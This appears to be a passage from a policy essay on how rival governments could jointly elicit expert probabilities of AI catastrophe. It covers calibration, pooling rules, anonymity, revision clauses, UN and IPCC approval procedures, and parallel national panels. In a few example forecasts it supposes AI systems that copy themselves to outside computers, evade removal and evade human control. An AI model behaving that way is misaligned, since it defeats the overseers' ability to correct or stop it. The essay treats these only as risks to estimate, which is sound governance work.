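Seed questions could be used as an entrance test, which is another possible compromise besides weighting experts only within their own panel. Each country would have 15 seats, and only nominees with a calibration score of at least 0.05 could fill them. A government could replace nominees who failed with other experts of its own and would keep its half of the weight. However, about three quarters of experts in Cooke's studies scored below 0.05. At that rate, each government would have to nominate about 60 people to fill its seats. Large countries might find that many machine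 learning experts, but few could find that many specialists in both AI and biosecurity.

### Fixing the rules before anyone answers

The organizers should settle the pooling rule before the experts answer, because afterward each government can see which rule favors it. They could demonstrate the rule by running the analysis program on invented answers in front of both delegations. If the delegations noticed a problem, such as a single estimate of zero making a geometric pool zero, they could correct it before anyone knew whom the correction would help.

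Seed questions are harder to agree on in advance because both governments need to know the questions are fair without the panelists seeing them. Each side could write 40 questions and let the other side's reviewers check them. A public lottery would then choose ten from each set, so a ministry that wanted to coach its experts would have to prepare them for all 80.

The main argument against fixing the rules early is that they may not suit the answers. If half the experts say 0.1% and half say 20%, the median is about 10%, which nobody on the panel believes. Analysts should still publish the figure produced by the agreed rules, but they can add another calculation and state that they chose it after seeing the answers.

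### Anonymity and accountability

Experts may not answer honestly under their own names if they fear their government or employer. But outsiders need to see the individual answers to check an elicitation properly. The usual compromise is to publish the panelists' names in one list and their answers in another, under code numbers.

Publishing experts' answers under codes instead of names can still reveal who said what. If a panel has only one virologist and the table of answers lists each expert's discipline, anyone who knows the panel's members can identify the virologist's answer. Organizers can avoid this by publishing a trait only when at least five panelists share it. But if all 15 members of a national panel answer below 1%, readers know that each member did, even if the codes stay secret. Someone should also paraphrase the experts' written arguments before publication so that colleagues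 can't identify the writers.

An expert who knows their own code can check that the organizers recorded their answer correctly, but a superior could demand to see the code. The organizers could let each expert check the record in private and then destroy the link between names and codes, but they could not then trace how any one person's view changed in a later round.

Anonymity also weakens accountability. A government that restricts an industry partly because of an expert's estimate may have to explain why anyone should trust that expert. Publishing each expert's seed-question score beside their estimate would help, since readers could see whether the highest and lowest figures came from experts who scored well. But the scores would not expose an expert who answered the seed questions carefully and then gave a politically convenient answer to the main one.

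Publishing dissent helps a government accept a result that its own experts opposed, because their view remains on the record. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes its findings as a "broad consensus" and says that no member is expected to endorse every point, but it does not publish their dissent. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, complain that the report smooths over disagreements that the panel's mandate requires it to document. Governments may quote only the dissent that suits them, but published probabilities at least show how large the dissent is, so a minister who cites one expert's 0.1% can be asked about the other 29 experts.

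### Reruns and revisions

If each government can rerun the analysis from the individual answers, neither has to trust the other's arithmetic. But each can also search for the version it prefers, because four pooling rules, three ways of weighting and two definitions of nationality produce 24 possible figures. The analysts could publish all 24 alongside the agreed one, so that both governments could see whether the choice of method affects a decision about a safety rule. It would not if every figure were above the level of risk that justifies the rule, but it would if only some were.

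The governments also need to agree on how to revise the estimate. Without an agreed procedure, one of them may treat new evidence as an attempt to change the terms, as the Soviet Union did after the 1958 conference. They could set fixed dates for revisions and list events that would trigger an earlier one.

Experts could state in advance how they would respond to such an event. Suppose they put the risk of catastrophe by 2050 at 2%, and see a 10% chance that by 2028 an AI system will copy itself to outside computers and evade removal. If they would raise their risk estimate to 8% after such an event, then to be consistent they must lower it to about 1.3% if none occurs by 2028, since 0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 1.3% is about 2%. Both governments would know in advance how much the estimate should change in either case.

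A government that dislikes the estimate could also use a revision clause to delay, by repeatedly demanding a new estimate and refusing to act in the meantime. The agreement should therefore keep the existing figure in force until the experts finish its replacement. No list of triggers will cover every surprise, so the governments would still need someone with authority to call an unscheduled round.

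### Government approval and the climate panel

Governments take part at the start and end of each IPCC report. Governments and observer organizations nominate authors, and a bureau of scientists elected by the governments chooses among them. The authors assess the published research in chapters, and government delegates then approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line, by consensus. The authors attend and can reject wording that contradicts their chapters.

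A government that has approved every sentence of an IPCC summary can hardly disown it later, but Tucker and colleagues regard this approval as the IPCC's most serious independence problem. In 2014, for example, governments reviewing a summary on climate policy removed graphs that grouped countries' emissions by income, although the graphs remained in the longer report. Because a government can delay a whole document over one sentence, authors also have reason to write sentences that nobody will oppose.

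*Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) suggested a less demanding rule. An advisory council could amend a report's wording by a two-thirds vote. It would seek consensus on the final text but could approve it by the same majority. In a large body, this would prevent one country from blocking a report. It would help less with two rivals, because a government outvoted on the danger posed by its own industry would probably reject the result.

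Approval after the fact works especially badly for probabilities. Delegates can soften a sentence without making it false, but if they bargain between 6% and 0.3% and settle on 2%, the result is neither an expert's estimate nor the output of a formula. Governments would do better to approve the questions, selection criteria and pooling rule at the start, and to attach comments at the end without changing the results. Cash and colleagues describe a similar sequence in the US National Assessment of Climate Change. Regional groups first helped set the agenda, which made the work more relevant and fairer, and a narrower group of experts then did the analysis.

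This arrangement requires a government to commit before it knows the results, and many would insist on a right to withdraw. Organizers could allow withdrawal until the experts submit their answers, and then publish the results whether or not both governments still support them.

### How existing AI bodies choose members

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) allows no more than two members of the UN panel to share a nationality or affiliation. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing country. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed all 40.

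The United States, China and Germany have two members each, and 34 other countries have one. American and Chinese experts together hold 10% of the seats, although by the panel's estimate their countries have 90% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. This distribution appeals to countries that use AI but don't build leading models. Tech Policy Press' *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue But Questions Linger Over Inclusion* raises the objection that the limit on members per country may exclude some of the world's best experts. An elicitation limited to the two leading AI powers would need far more than two experts from each.

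The UN General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American representative called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence." The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, quotes an American delegate as saying, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies." The delegate also complained that the selection lacked transparency. The United States objected even though two Americans serve on the panel, so including members from a country does not by itself secure its government's acceptance.

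Other governments supported the panel but wanted safeguards. Britain asked the members to agree on and publish rules for handling disagreement. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that governments wanted to limit the UN itself to administrative and logistical support. The UN says it does not review or approve the panel's findings. But Tucker and colleagues found that the July report did not explain how members settle disagreements, and they found no published declarations of individual members' interests.

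The International AI Safety Report separates national representation from authorship. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) states that 29 nations, the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development each nominated one representative to a panel that advises the chair, Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel. More than 100 experts contributed, and the independent experts who wrote the report had full discretion over its content. Governments can therefore give their views without approving the text. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* adds that the report should acknowledge where and why experts disagree.

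Both bodies review existing research, and neither elicits probabilities of catastrophe. The UN panel's July report warns that the gap between AI's abilities and methods for managing its risks may lead to catastrophic outcomes, but it doesn't estimate how likely they are. It does use elicited figures in economics, such as economists' median forecast that AI will add 1.2% a year to US productivity growth by 2030, so the panel's members evidently don't object to expert forecasts in principle.

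### Who could convene an elicitation

The United Nations plans to hold its next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss the panel's findings, in New York in 2027. Anyone who wants a joint elicitation to inform that meeting would have to settle the rules well beforehand, since the Delphi rounds alone could take several months.

The UN panel is an obvious candidate, because it can form working groups and publish short reports on particular topics. But its mandate is to analyze existing research, and a new elicitation might exceed that. The mandate also excludes military uses of AI, so the panel could not estimate the total risk if some of it came from weapons. American opposition would also make it harder for any result to persuade Washington.

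The International AI Safety Report already has a network of national nominees and a tradition of independent authorship. Governments would have to agree to a new task for it. Each country's single representative could help choose experts but could not serve as a national panel.

Scientific academies or the International Dialogues on AI Safety could start sooner because they don't need a UN vote. But they would have less authority, and a government could disown what its scientists had said, as the Soviet government did in 1960. Perhaps the most practical course is for two academies to run the elicitation and the UN panel to assess it afterward as published research. Washington could then examine the original results without accepting the UN's authority over AI.

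### Two panels instead of one figure

A skeptic would say that rivals will reject any unwelcome estimate, however fair the procedure. A government that believes it is winning a race to build advanced AI has little to gain from a high estimate of the danger, and it can always find a flaw in a translation or a seed question. The United States voted against the UN panel's membership five months before the panel published its first report, so it was not objecting to any finding.

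Fair procedures can make the result harder to reject. A government that approved the wording, chose half the experts and reran the analysis would have fewer excuses, and its own scientists could say so. But fair procedures can't force a government to accept a figure, and each condition added to a joint estimate gives both sides another opportunity to withdraw.

Parallel panels avoid many of these conditions. Each government questions its own experts, and the two publish a comparison without combining the answers.

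| Matter | One joint figure | Parallel panels |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the questions | Both governments must agree | Both governments must agree |
| The other country's experts | Each government must accept them | Each government can discount them |
| Weight of each country | Both governments must agree | No weights needed |
| Analysts | Both governments must trust one team | Each government uses its own |
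| Timing of the results | One joint release | A simultaneous exchange |

The two governments have to exchange their panels' estimates simultaneously so that neither can adjust its own after seeing the other's. Each could deposit a sealed copy with a neutral country before the agreed date. After the panels had read each other's reasons, the governments could repeat the exercise to see whether the gap between the estimates had narrowed.

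The comparison is most useful if both panels estimate the same steps. Suppose Country A's panel gives a 40% chance that companies will deploy AI systems able to evade human control by 2040, and a 15% chance that such systems would then cause a catastrophe by 2050, for an overall estimate of 6%. Country B's panel gives 30% and 1%, for an overall estimate of 0.3%. The overall estimates differ by a factor of 20, but the panels nearly agree on the first step. Almost all of the gap comes from the second step, where they differ by a factor of 15. The governments could then commission joint work on how quickly people could detect and stop such a system, without first deciding whose overall estimate was right.

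Even with parallel panels, a government could choose compliant experts. But if Country B's experts gave 1% for the second step without explaining how operators would regain control, readers in both countries could see the omission. Agreement between the panels could also be misleading, because experts who have read the same research can share the same mistake.
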